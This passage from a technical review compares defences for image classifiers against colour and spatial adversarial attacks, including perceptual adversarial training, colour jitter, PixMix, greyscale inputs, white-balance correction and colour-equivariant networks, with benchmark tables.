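$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

PGD adjusts the two pictures $x'$ and $x''$ together to increase the distance between their features, which are the logits in the experiments below. The first table shows results for ResNet-18. A picture counts as correct under ReColorAdv or StAdv only if the model also classifies it correctly under the training attack. The union also includes attacks with larger L-infinity and L2 changes.

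| Dataset and training attack | Penalty | Clean | ReColorAdv | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | No | 88.5% | 66.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.3% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ImageNette, L2 | No | 88.9% | 72.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNette, L2 | Yes | 85.2% | 75.3% | 18.0% | 6.8% |

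The largest gains are against StAdv. The CIFAR-10 rows show little about colour, because ReColorAdv succeeded on almost no images where the training attack had failed. On ImageNette, which is more informative, adding ReColorAdv to the training attack lowered accuracy by 12.8 points without the penalty and 7.8 points with it. Clean accuracy falls by about 3 to 4 points with L2 training but 10 points with L-infinity training on CIFAR-10.

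Combining the penalty with PAT works better. These CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-50 with AlexNet-bounded training:

| LPIPS limit | Penalty weight | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 60.8% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9% | 64.6% | 34.9% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 80.5% | 31.4% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
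| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 67.5% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.7% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

The third row is the most useful for a defender worried about mild recolouring. It nearly matches training on ReColorAdv at double the bound and keeps far more accuracy under L-infinity noise, but loses 7 points of clean accuracy. The results change so sharply between weights of 0.05 and 0.1 that the weight needs careful tuning. This sharp change is also a reason to run a black-box check, because the penalty may have made gradients less useful to the attacks without removing the errors.

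Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT and the penalty on a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA:

| Training, ResNet-50 | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, 4800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with variation penalty | 69.4% | 29.5% |

The paper's main text gives 22.6% for the best Lp-trained network, but its detailed results table gives 25.0%, so PAT's lead is either 3.6 points or 1.2. Its clean accuracy is also 3.4 points higher than the L2 network's, so PAT is the better choice on either figure. Adding the penalty raises UA2 by 3.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6.

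Meta noise generation raises UA2 without using a perceptual distance. It trains a second network to produce the noise that best helps the classifier learn to resist several Lp attacks at once. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, it reached a UA2 of 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L-infinity training, and a clean accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 86.5%.

### Newer penalties and metrics

The 2025 penalty of Dai and colleagues measures the distance from the original picture to an attacked one, while variation measures the distance between two attacked ones. Because the original belongs to the permitted set, the variation for any picture is between one and two times the distance in the 2025 penalty. The newer theory also drops the assumption that the test attack's set contains the training set. This suits colour attacks better, since an L-infinity ball and a set of recoloured pictures usually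 overlap only in part. Dai and colleagues consider one-off defenses such as PAT too weak across attacks, so they combine their penalty with fine-tuning.

Other researchers have tried to make the metric itself more robust. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that DreamSim, a newer perceptual metric, is vulnerable to adversarial changes, as LPIPS is. The paper builds more robust metrics from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. An earlier metric, LipSim, uses a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, which guarantees a limit on how much an attacker can change the distance.

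If PAT used a metric that matches human perception more closely than LPIPS, training might include the faint noise that LPIPS wrongly excludes. The change would help little against wide recolouring, because the metric would still assign a large distance to a car that has changed from green to purple.

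## Colour jitter, AugMix, PixMix and other augmentation

Adversarial training, including PAT, searches for a harmful version of each training picture. Data augmentation instead alters the pictures at random, which takes far less computation and often lowers clean accuracy little or not at all. It works well against attacks with only a few settings, such as a hue shift. On its own it does little against attacks that can adjust thousands of values, but adding PixMix, a form of augmentation, to L-infinity training improves robustness to unseen attacks on CIFAR-10.

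### How each method alters a picture

Colour jitter randomly changes the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of the whole image and keeps its label. Software often measures hue shifts as fractions of a full turn of the colour wheel, so the range of −0.5 to 0.5 that *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses in its random tests covers the entire wheel.

AugMix makes several copies of a picture, gives each a short chain of random edits, such as a rotation or a cut in the number of colour levels, and blends the results with the original. The full method also has a consistency loss. The network classifies the original and two separately mixed versions, which gives three lists of class probabilities, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. If $M$ is their average, the loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

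$$\text{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{c}p_i(c)\log\frac{p_i(c)}{M(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. Suppose the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both mixed versions, with the rest on "car". The average for "truck" is 0.7 and the loss is about 0.05. Three identical answers would give a loss of zero. TRADES has a similar term, but it compares the clean picture with the worst variant it can find, while AugMix uses random variants.

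PixMix blends training pictures with intricate images that belong to no class. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with the training picture or, half the time, a copy with one random edit.
2. Draw a number of mixing rounds, from zero to four.
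3. In each round, take either a freshly edited copy of the training picture or an image from the collection. Add it to the current picture or multiply the two, with random weights.

PixMix applies about two edits per picture on average, compared with up to nine for AugMix. AugMix's consistency loss at least triples the memory used per batch.

Stylized training replaces a photograph's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting. The usual tool is adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN). A pretrained network $f$ turns the photograph $c$ and the painting $s$ into channels of features, and AdaIN gives each of the photograph's channels the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the painting's:

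$$z=\sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c)-\mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))}+\mu(f(s))$$

If a channel has mean 10 and spread 2 in the photograph but mean 5 and spread 1 in the painting, a value of 14 becomes 7, because both are two spreads above their means. A second network turns the adjusted values $z$ back into a picture. High and low values stay in the same places, so outlines mostly survive, but the texture no longer helps predict the label, and the classifier has to rely more on shape.

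### What random sampling can cover

Suppose a network mislabels a picture of a car only when the hue shift falls within a certain 10-degree band. A random shift has a 1 in 36 chance of landing in that band. Over 200 passes through the training data, the network would see the picture with such a shift five or six times on average, and the chance of never seeing it is about 0.4%. Training therefore has a good chance to correct the error.

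ReColorAdv is far harder to cover with random augmentation. Laidlaw and Feizi's CIELUV grid has 16,384 colours, or 49,152 adjustable values. Even if each value could only move up or down by a fixed amount, the number of combinations would have about 14,800 digits. Training for 200 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images samples only 10 million combinations.

This count overstates the attacker's freedom, because a CIFAR picture has at most 1,024 different colours and the smoothness penalty pushes neighbouring grid colours to change in similar ways. But even 30 independent choices between two settings would give more than a billion combinations.

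A network can generalize from the combinations it sees, so it doesn't need to see them all. The more serious problem is that random changes largely cancel out. In a simplified model, an attack has $d$ values, and moving any one of them by its limit raises or lowers the loss by the same amount $g$. An optimizer picks the harmful direction every time and raises the loss by $dg$. If the directions are random, some changes raise the loss and others lower it, and the typical net change is only $\sqrt{d}\,g$. The optimized change is therefore larger by a factor of

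$$\frac{dg}{\sqrt{d}\,g}=\sqrt{d}$$

The factor is 1 for a single hue angle, about 2.2 for five edits and about 222 for 49,152 grid values. The last figure falls to 55 if we count only the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR picture, and smoothness lowers it further. Even so, a randomly recoloured training picture is usually a very weak version of what ReColorAdv would produce.

Results on ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of unseen attacks, fit this account. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks with the attacks' settings chosen at random and then optimized. DeepAugment passes training pictures through an image-processing network with distorted weights. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels.

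| Training | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimized settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L2, bound 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The three augmentation methods add 4 to 5 points when the settings are random and 1 to 3 when the attacker optimizes them. L2 training helps only against optimized settings.

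### Colour jitter against colour attacks

Few studies test colour jitter against an attacker who searches for colours that fool the classifier. In the clearest test, from 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 pictures and on copies with randomly shifted hue and saturation, then attacked it with up to 1,000 such shifts per picture.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
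|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| L-infinity training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 with colour jitter | 89.9% | 69.1% |

Colour jitter raised accuracy under attack by 63 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 4, while L-infinity adversarial training hardly helped. The attack tries a thousand random combinations of only two settings, which leaves few large gaps in the range it searches, so a gradient attack over the same range would probably not do much better.

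With jitter, accuracy under attack is still about 21 points below clean accuracy, partly because jitter reduces the average error over random colours, while an attacker needs only one colour that causes a mistake. If a network mislabels a picture at 1% of the possible colour settings, it is right on 99% of random versions of that picture, but an attacker who tries 1,000 random settings is almost certain to fool it.

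Hosseini and Poovendran expected their network to remain vulnerable to other semantic attacks. ReColorAdv is an obvious one to try, but Laidlaw and Feizi didn't test it against a network trained with colour jitter, and such a test is hard to find elsewhere.

The nearest substitute is the colour-matrix attack of Chen and colleagues, which can use a separate matrix for each of 16 groups of colours. Each matrix, including its offset, has 12 adjustable numbers. In 2020 they retrained a CIFAR-10 network in several ways and tested it on 900 attacked pictures. For this test, they had made the pictures to fool the original network by only a narrow margin.

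| Added to the training pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.1% | 68.6% |
| Random colour matrices | 78.7% | 68.7% |
| Optimized colour matrices | 75.6% | 79.7% |

Random matrices improved the result by one picture out of 900, and by about one point on the pictures described earlier that fooled the original network by a wide margin.

However, the comparison is unfair to random augmentation. Chen and colleagues drew every random entry as an increase of 0 to 0.25, whereas the optimized entries could rise or fall by up to 0.25. The random versions could therefore only brighten a picture, and random changes in both directions might have helped more. All the scores are probably too high, because the pictures were made to fool only the original network.

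Random edits did much better when Hsiung and colleagues combined them with L-infinity training, closing about two thirds of the gap to GAT. The attack in that experiment had only five settings, so random sampling could cover much more of it.

### When jitter removes useful colour

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, the 2026 study of a robot under a coloured spotlight, tests jitter against a physical attack with six settings: the light's hue, saturation, value, intensity, height and beam angle. The attacker can't see inside the robot's model, so the search relies on trial runs. The jitter covered every hue and wide ranges of saturation and brightness. These are the success rates on one set of simulated tasks:

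| Training | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimized spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Colour jitter | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |

The two other sets of tasks showed the same pattern, although in one, jitter lowered success in normal light from 58.4% to 50.2%. For the jittered model, an optimized light was no more harmful than a random one. Either no harmful light remained within the permitted range, or the lights found by the search were harmful only to the undefended model. A defender repeating the test should rerun the search on the jittered model.

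Jitter has a serious drawback that the simulated results don't show. On a real robot that had to pick out a red or a blue ball on command, jitter lowered the success rate without an attack from 78.8% to at most 48.8%, because the model had learned to ignore colour. ChromaGuard, the defense that keeps hue fixed, reached 95.0% on the same task. Full-range hue jitter is therefore suitable only when colour doesn't help to determine the label. On CIFAR-10, where colour helps a little, jitter lowered the clean accuracy of Hosseini and Poovendran's network by 3.7 points.

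### Adding augmentation to L-infinity training

PixMix by itself gives little protection against pixel attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks within an L-infinity bound of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Accuracy was 8.7% with ordinary training, 13.2% with AugMix and 17.9% with PixMix. On ImageNet, attacks within the same bound reduced the accuracy of every augmented network they tested to zero.

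It is more useful in combination. Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix to L-infinity training, using the TRADES loss, and measured UA2, the mean accuracy under eight unseen attacks. These are their 2023 results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L-infinity 4/255 + PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
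| L-infinity 8/255 + PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

An ordinary network scored 7.4% UA2, so PixMix alone adds 7.6 points, though on a different architecture. Adding PixMix to L-infinity training at 4/255 raises UA2 by a similar 7.8 points, which suggests that the two methods correct different errors. It also restores 2.1 points of clean accuracy. L-infinity training at 4/255 with PixMix beats training at 8/255 without it on both UA2 and clean accuracy.

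More training data helped more than PixMix did. The network mentioned earlier, trained at 4/255 with 50 million generated pictures, reached 51.5% UA2 and 92.4% clean accuracy. PixMix is an option for a defender who can't generate or train on that much data.

A consistency loss can also improve adversarial training. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) varied the colour balance of CIFAR-10 images while adversarially training a ResNet-18. Adding a Jensen-Shannon consistency loss raised clean accuracy from 82.3% to 84.4% and accuracy under a strong pixel attack from 49.9% to 51.5%. The experiment didn't include a colour attack, so the gain shows only that colour augmentation is compatible with Lp robustness.

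### Why AugMix's score fell on ImageNet

On full ImageNet, augmentation without adversarial training gives low UA2 scores. CutMix replaces part of a picture with a patch from another and mixes the labels in proportion. Moex does something similar with the mean and spread of a network's internal features. Kaufmann and colleagues reported these 2023 results for ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
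|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.0% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 1.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 6.0% |
| Moex | 79.1% | 6.0% |

Elsewhere the same paper reports 1.6% for ordinary training, which would put DeepAugment with AugMix only 0.2 points ahead. The combination also scores below AugMix alone (3.5%) and DeepAugment alone (3.0%). Differences of a point or two are therefore weak evidence for choosing between these methods.

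CutMix has a clearer gain and also higher clean accuracy. But most of the gain is on two attacks, Elastic, which warps the picture (accuracy rises from 4.4% to 17.9%), and Wood, which overlays a grain pattern (from 6.3% to 15.5%). Accuracy under Kaleidoscope, which adds coloured polygons, is still only 0.1%.

The first version of the benchmark made AugMix look much better. There Kang and colleagues credited it with a gain of 10 points, from 13.2 to 23.2:

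| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | AugMix | Core attack in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 20.1 | 34.3 | No |
| Elastic | 24.9 | 38.8 | Yes |
| JPEG | 1.8 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Fog | 15.8 | 28.6 | No |
| Snow | 11.9 | 24.7 | Yes |
| Gabor | 4.9 | 11.1 | Yes |
| Mean | 13.2 | 23.2 | |

L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes, and Fog together account for 4.5 of the 10 points. Neither is in the 2023 core set, which includes new attacks such as Glitch and Kaleidoscope that are very difficult for an ordinary ResNet-50.

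The old scores aren't accuracies either. For each attack $A$, the first version added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divided by a reference total:

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

ATA is the best accuracy at a given attack strength among networks trained against that attack. If ATA averages 67% across the six strengths, a network with 60% accuracy at the weakest strength and 0% at the other five would score 15. UA2 uses only the medium strength, where this network could score zero.

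The old attacks were also easier to resist because each one pushed the picture towards one randomly chosen wrong class out of 100, whereas the newer attacks succeed if the network gives any wrong label out of 1,000.

AugMix's relative improvement is fairly similar in the two versions. It multiplied the old score by about 1.8 and UA2 by about 2.2, from 1.6% to 3.5%. AugMix makes a network somewhat harder to fool, but accuracy under a medium-strength attack is still very low.

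### Stylized pictures and texture

Stylized training improved the score less than AugMix did on the first version of the benchmark, although it is designed to reduce reliance on texture. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet scored 14.6, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary network. On Gabor noise, the most texture-like of the six attacks, the ordinary network scored 4.9, the stylized one 8.1 and AugMix 11.1. An optimized texture can evidently still fool a network trained on many random painted textures.

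Stylized training helps more against changes that no attacker has optimized. In Hendrycks and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it lowered the error rate on paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 63.8% to 58.5%, the best result of the eight methods they compared, but raised the error rate on ordinary photographs from 23.9% to 25.4%.

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues, 2025) applies style transfer to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scene. The method divides a street photograph into cells by scattering random points over it and assigning each pixel to the nearest point. Each cell can take its style from a different painting, so texture changes abruptly in places unrelated to the objects.

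Robustness to noise, blur and contrast changes is average performance on the damaged pictures divided by performance on the originals. It rose from 27% to 54% for DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, with 16 cells, and from 33% to 58% for SegFormer, a transformer, with four cells. Stylizing every cell lowered performance on ordinary photographs, but stylizing only a quarter or half of the cells preserved nearly all of that performance.

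The adversarial results are less convincing because the attack was FGSM, which adds pixel noise in a single gradient step. Stylized training improved relative accuracy under this attack by up to 61%, and the partly stylized versions did best. Hamscher and colleagues didn't use a stronger multi-step attack or one that optimizes texture.

Their experiments also show that relying on shape doesn't make a network robust. For comparison, they trained networks on pictures with the texture smoothed away and the edges preserved. These networks relied on shape more than any others in the study but were the least robust to FGSM. A high shape-bias score therefore can't replace testing the network against optimized textures.

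## Grayscale inputs, colour correction and colour-equivariant networks

Augmentation makes a network rely less on colour by training it on many recoloured pictures. A defender can also discard colour, correct it before classification, or design the network to treat different hues alike. Each of these methods cancels one family of colour changes and does much less against others. Grayscale conversion fails against ReColorAdv. Researchers have tested the other two methods mainly on preset colour shifts, which are easier to resist than optimized attacks.

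### Greyscale against ReColorAdv

In the 2019 test described earlier, Laidlaw and Feizi ran ReColorAdv through the conversion step. They also tried greyscale on a network trained against the attack.

| Network | Clean | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | ReColorAdv, RGB | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, colour | 92.2% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, greyscale | 88.3% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained on ReColorAdv, colour | 88.7% | 45.8% | 43.5% | 5.7% |
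| Trained on ReColorAdv, greyscale | 85.8% | 38.9% | 40.8% | 4.2% |

Converting inputs to grayscale lowers the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 3.9 points and raises its accuracy under the main attack by 1.1 points. It worsens every result for the network trained on ReColorAdv. That network's accuracy under attack falls by 6.9 points, and lower clean accuracy explains only about 1.5 of them, so the grayscale version is also more sensitive to the attack.

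The defense fails because most colour changes also change luma, the value a greyscale copy records. The earlier hue rotation from soft red, (200, 60, 60), to mustard yellow, (200, 200, 60), raises luma from about 102 to 184. If the red pixel lies next to a grey one, (102, 102, 102), the two match in the original greyscale copy. Hue rotation doesn't affect grey, so after the rotation they differ by 82 and an edge appears between them. The opposite rotation can erase an edge. An attacker who controls only hue can therefore still alter the outlines that a greyscale network depends on.

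ReColorAdv shifts colours less than this, but it can also change brightness directly. Its CIELUV limit allows L to change by 6 units, which for a mid-grey pixel is about 15 steps out of 255, nearly twice the usual L-infinity limit.

### Attacks that greyscale can remove

Greyscale conversion works against an attack that leaves the converted quantity unchanged. There are several ways to make a greyscale copy, and each suits different attacks:

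| Attack | What it leaves unchanged | Greyscale copy that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial chroma-shift | Luma | Luma |
| ColorFool, cAdv | CIELAB lightness | CIELAB lightness |
| Random hue and saturation shifts | HSV value | Largest of the three RGB values |
| ReColorAdv, ACE, brightness, contrast | None of these | None |

Rounding, and clipping of colours that fall outside the RGB range, can leave small traces even in the matching copy.

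The attack in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* is the clearest case for grayscale inputs. It slightly displaces the U and V colour channels and leaves luma alone, so giving the classifier only a luma copy of the image should remove nearly all of the attack's effect. The attack fooled an ordinary network on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, excluding those with little colour.

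*Back in Black* (2021) explains that ColorFool preserves CIELAB lightness, which differs from the luma used in standard greyscale conversion. For example, pure blue and a dark grey with RGB values of 76 have the same lightness, but their lumas are 29 and 76. Standard greyscale conversion would therefore weaken ColorFool's attack without removing it, so a defender should keep the CIELAB lightness channel instead.

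Taking the largest RGB value would cancel the hue rotation in the example above, since both pixels become 200. But it also turns pure red and white into the same grey, so white letters on a bright red sign would vanish.

How much clean accuracy is lost with greyscale inputs depends on the data and probably on whether the network is retrained on them. The chroma-shift paper reports that accuracy fell from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on a set of larger photographs, but it doesn't mention retraining the networks on greyscale pictures. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette did train on greyscale pictures in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024), and clean accuracy stayed within about 1.2 points of the colour network's on all six datasets, including CIFAR-10.

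An attacker facing a grayscale classifier can also change things other than colour. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) tested a grayscale ResNet against a system that alters images to fool a given model. The ResNet wasn't robust to these images, and the system appeared to change objects' shapes more and their colours less.

A milder option is to remove colour only some of the time during training. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (2021) randomly replaces colour channels with greyscale or sketch-like versions, which encourages the network to use structure as well as colour.

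### Correcting the colour of the light

People see a white shirt as white in both daylight and lamplight, an ability known as colour constancy. Cameras imitate it with white balance, which estimates the colour of the light and rescales the red, green and blue channels to compensate. When the estimate is wrong, the whole photograph has a colour cast.

Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, measured how white-balance errors affect image classifiers. They started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each also rendered with five colour temperatures and two camera styles. To simulate an error in a new picture, their program finds the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and applies a blend of their recorded colour changes. These simulated errors lowered the accuracy of six ordinary networks on the ImageNet validation pictures by 10 to 11 points. This is an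 average over preset errors, so an attacker who chose the worst setting for each picture would lower accuracy further.

They also rendered 518 raw camera files with different white-balance settings to produce about 15,000 test pictures. The table shows AlexNet's accuracy on these pictures. The last column shows its accuracy when a correction program processes the pictures before classification.

| Training pictures | Correct balance | Wrong balance | Wrong balance, then corrected |
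|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| Corrected | 78.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| With random RGB shifts | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| With simulated white-balance errors | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Correcting colours at test time recovers about two thirds of the lost accuracy without retraining. Training on simulated colour errors does slightly better and makes the correction unnecessary. Training with simple random RGB shifts comes within a percentage point of that result, so a defender who already uses colour jitter has little to gain here from a correction program.

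### Which recolourings a correction can undo

The simplest correction is the grey-world method, which assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey. It divides each channel $k$ by its average and multiplies by a common target $m$. If an attacker has multiplied the channel by a factor $c_k$, the factor cancels:

$$\frac{m\,c_k x_k}{\text{mean}(c_k x_k)}=\frac{m\,x_k}{\text{mean}(x_k)}$$

A uniform digital tint of this kind therefore disappears, unless it was strong enough to push values past 255.

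A coloured lamp is harder to undo because the camera adjusts tones and colours after the light reaches the sensor, so the lamp's effect on the finished file is no longer a simple multiplication. Afifi and Brown found that channel scaling gave inadequate results on finished photographs. They instead used a correction program that fits a formula with squares and products of the three channels. No formula can restore missing information, though. Under a pure red lamp, the green and blue channels are almost empty, so rescaling them mostly amplifies noise.

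These corrections cannot undo a hue rotation. A rotation that turns soft red into mustard yellow multiplies the green value by 3.3 and leaves blue unchanged. The same rotation turns soft green, (60, 200, 60), into cyan, (60, 200, 200), which multiplies blue by 3.3 and leaves green unchanged. No single set of channel factors can reverse both changes. Grey surfaces stay grey, so a program that checks neutral objects for a colour cast finds nothing to correct. ReColorAdv can also shift different colours in different directions, and a correction removes only the part of the shift that resembles a change in lighting.

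The correction can also cause errors. A photograph of a lawn is mostly green, so the grey-world method would tint it magenta. An attacker could exploit this by placing a large coloured object at the edge of the scene, which would shift the average and change the colour of everything else. Afifi and Brown tested only preset camera errors, so the correction may not withstand an attack optimized through it.

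### Colour-invariant layers

A colour-invariant layer builds the correction into the network by replacing raw channel values with quantities that a change of light barely affects. One example is the ratio between two neighbouring pixels in one channel, which stays the same when both are multiplied by the same factor. Such ratios also work when the light varies gradually across the scene, which a single correction for the whole picture can't handle.

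Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, tested an existing layer of this type, CIConv-W, while developing a different approach. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are car models and paint colour is mostly irrelevant, CIConv-W raised clean accuracy from 76.5% to 79.5% and average accuracy over hue shifts covering the whole colour wheel from 55.6% to 78.7%. On tiny images it lowered clean accuracy, from 93.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.3% to 38.8% on CIFAR-100, so a defender should test such a layer at the resolution the classifier will use.

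### Sharing weights across hues

Lengyel and colleagues' own method keeps colour information but makes the network use the same shape detectors for every hue. An ordinary network trained mostly on red cars may learn a wheel-and-bonnet detector that works only on red ones. A colour-equivariant network makes hue-rotated copies of each filter, so what it learns from red cars also applies to green and blue ones.

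In the first layer, a filter $\psi$ gives one response at each position $x$ for each hue rotation $k$:

$$[f\star\psi](x,k)=\sum_y f(y)\cdot H(k)\,\psi(y-x)$$

Here $f$ is the image and $H(k)$ rotates the filter's three colour weights around the line from black to white in RGB space. Rotating the image's colours has the same effect as rotating the filter the other way, so a hue shift only moves each response to a different $k$. Later layers also share their weights across $k$.

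A one-pixel filter with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) responds to red. Rotating it by 120 and 240 degrees gives a green filter, (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and a blue one, (−0.5, −0.5, 1).

| Pixel | Red filter | Green filter | Blue filter | Largest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft red (200, 60, 60) | 140 | −70 | −70 | 140 |
| Turned by 120°, (60, 200, 60) | −70 | 140 | −70 | 140 |
| Turned by 60°, (200, 200, 60) | 70 | 70 | −140 | 70 |

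After a 120-degree turn, the three responses are the same numbers in a different order. This is equivariance, and the order still records which colour the pixel was. The largest response doesn't change at all, which is invariance, and it no longer reveals the colour. In symbols, where $T$ is the hue shift, $T'$ the reordering and $\Phi$ the layer:

$$\text{equivariance: }\Phi(Tx)=T'\Phi(x),\qquad \text{invariance: }\Phi(Tx)=\Phi(x)$$

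The networks that Lengyel and colleagues tested on photographs have equivariant early layers, then pool the responses over hue to make the output invariant. Without this pooling, the network was no more robust to hue shifts than an ordinary one, so the robustness comes from invariance. Equivariance lets the network compare colours within the picture before it discards the overall hue.

The method works less well for angles that aren't built into the network. The 60-degree turn, which isn't built in, halves the largest response.

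### Clipping at the edge of RGB

More rotations would narrow the gaps, but rotated colours can fall outside the RGB range. Rotating pure red, (255, 0, 0), by 60 degrees around the black-to-white line gives (170, 170, −85). A picture can't contain negative blue, so software clips it to zero. Rotating the clipped colour back gives (227, 57, 57), a paler red. Using three rotations avoids this problem, because a 120-degree rotation only swaps the channels.

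In 2024, Yang and colleagues avoided clipping by shifting the hue of the input picture in HSL, a colour space similar to HSV, instead of rotating the filters. With four rotations, this cut the mismatch between shifted pictures and shifted features by a factor of more than 1,000. The practical gain over the network with clipped colours was small. On computer-drawn shapes in colours missing from the training set, the error rate fell from 0.6% to zero, while an ordinary network got 51% wrong.

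### Accuracy under preset hue shifts

Lengyel and colleagues used three rotations for their 2023 results. The hue columns give accuracy averaged over hue shifts from −180 to 180 degrees. Flowers-102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 hue | Flowers clean | Flowers hue | ImageNet clean | ImageNet hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 85.3% | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
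| Equivariant, first two stages | 93.9% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Equivariant throughout | 93.7% | 90.9% | 68.2% | 33.3% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary + colour jitter | 93.0% | 92.9% | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| First two stages + jitter | 93.9% | 93.8% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |
| Throughout + jitter | 93.5% | 93.4% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |

Equivariance in the first two stages improves accuracy under hue shifts without reducing clean accuracy. Colour jitter alone improves hue-shift accuracy more, especially on Flowers-102. The two work well together because jitter covers the hue angles between the network's built-in rotations, and an equivariant network needs only mild jitter to cover them.

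For a ResNet-18 with about the same number of weights, equivariance in two stages doubles the number of multiplications, and equivariance throughout nearly triples it. On ImageNet, the fully equivariant network also loses clean accuracy, partly because it has to be narrower to keep the number of weights constant. Equivariance in two stages, combined with jitter, is the better starting point for most tasks.

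### Saturation and brightness

Hue is circular, but saturation and brightness have a lowest and a highest value. The 2024 network shifts them along a line and clips values that pass either end, which loses information. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, map the range onto a circle instead, so that a value that reaches one end turns back. This reduces the equivariance error for saturation from 0.445 to almost zero.

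However, the "perfect" equivariance applies to movement around that circle, which differs from an ordinary saturation edit. A quarter turn raises a pixel of saturation 0.5 to 1 but lowers a pixel of saturation 1 to 0.5. Neither a saturation slider in a photo app nor the saturation edit in the composite attack raises some pixels' saturation while lowering that of others.

The 2026 tests lowered saturation or luminance (the L of HSL) by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100:

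| Network | Clean | Lower saturation | Lower luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0% | 52.4% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary + colour jitter | 67.7% | 56.9% | 40.8% |
| Saturation-equivariant | 64.9% | 58.7% | 28.6% |
| Luminance-equivariant | 65.3% | 50.9% | 47.4% |
| Both | 60.7% | 54.0% | 43.3% |

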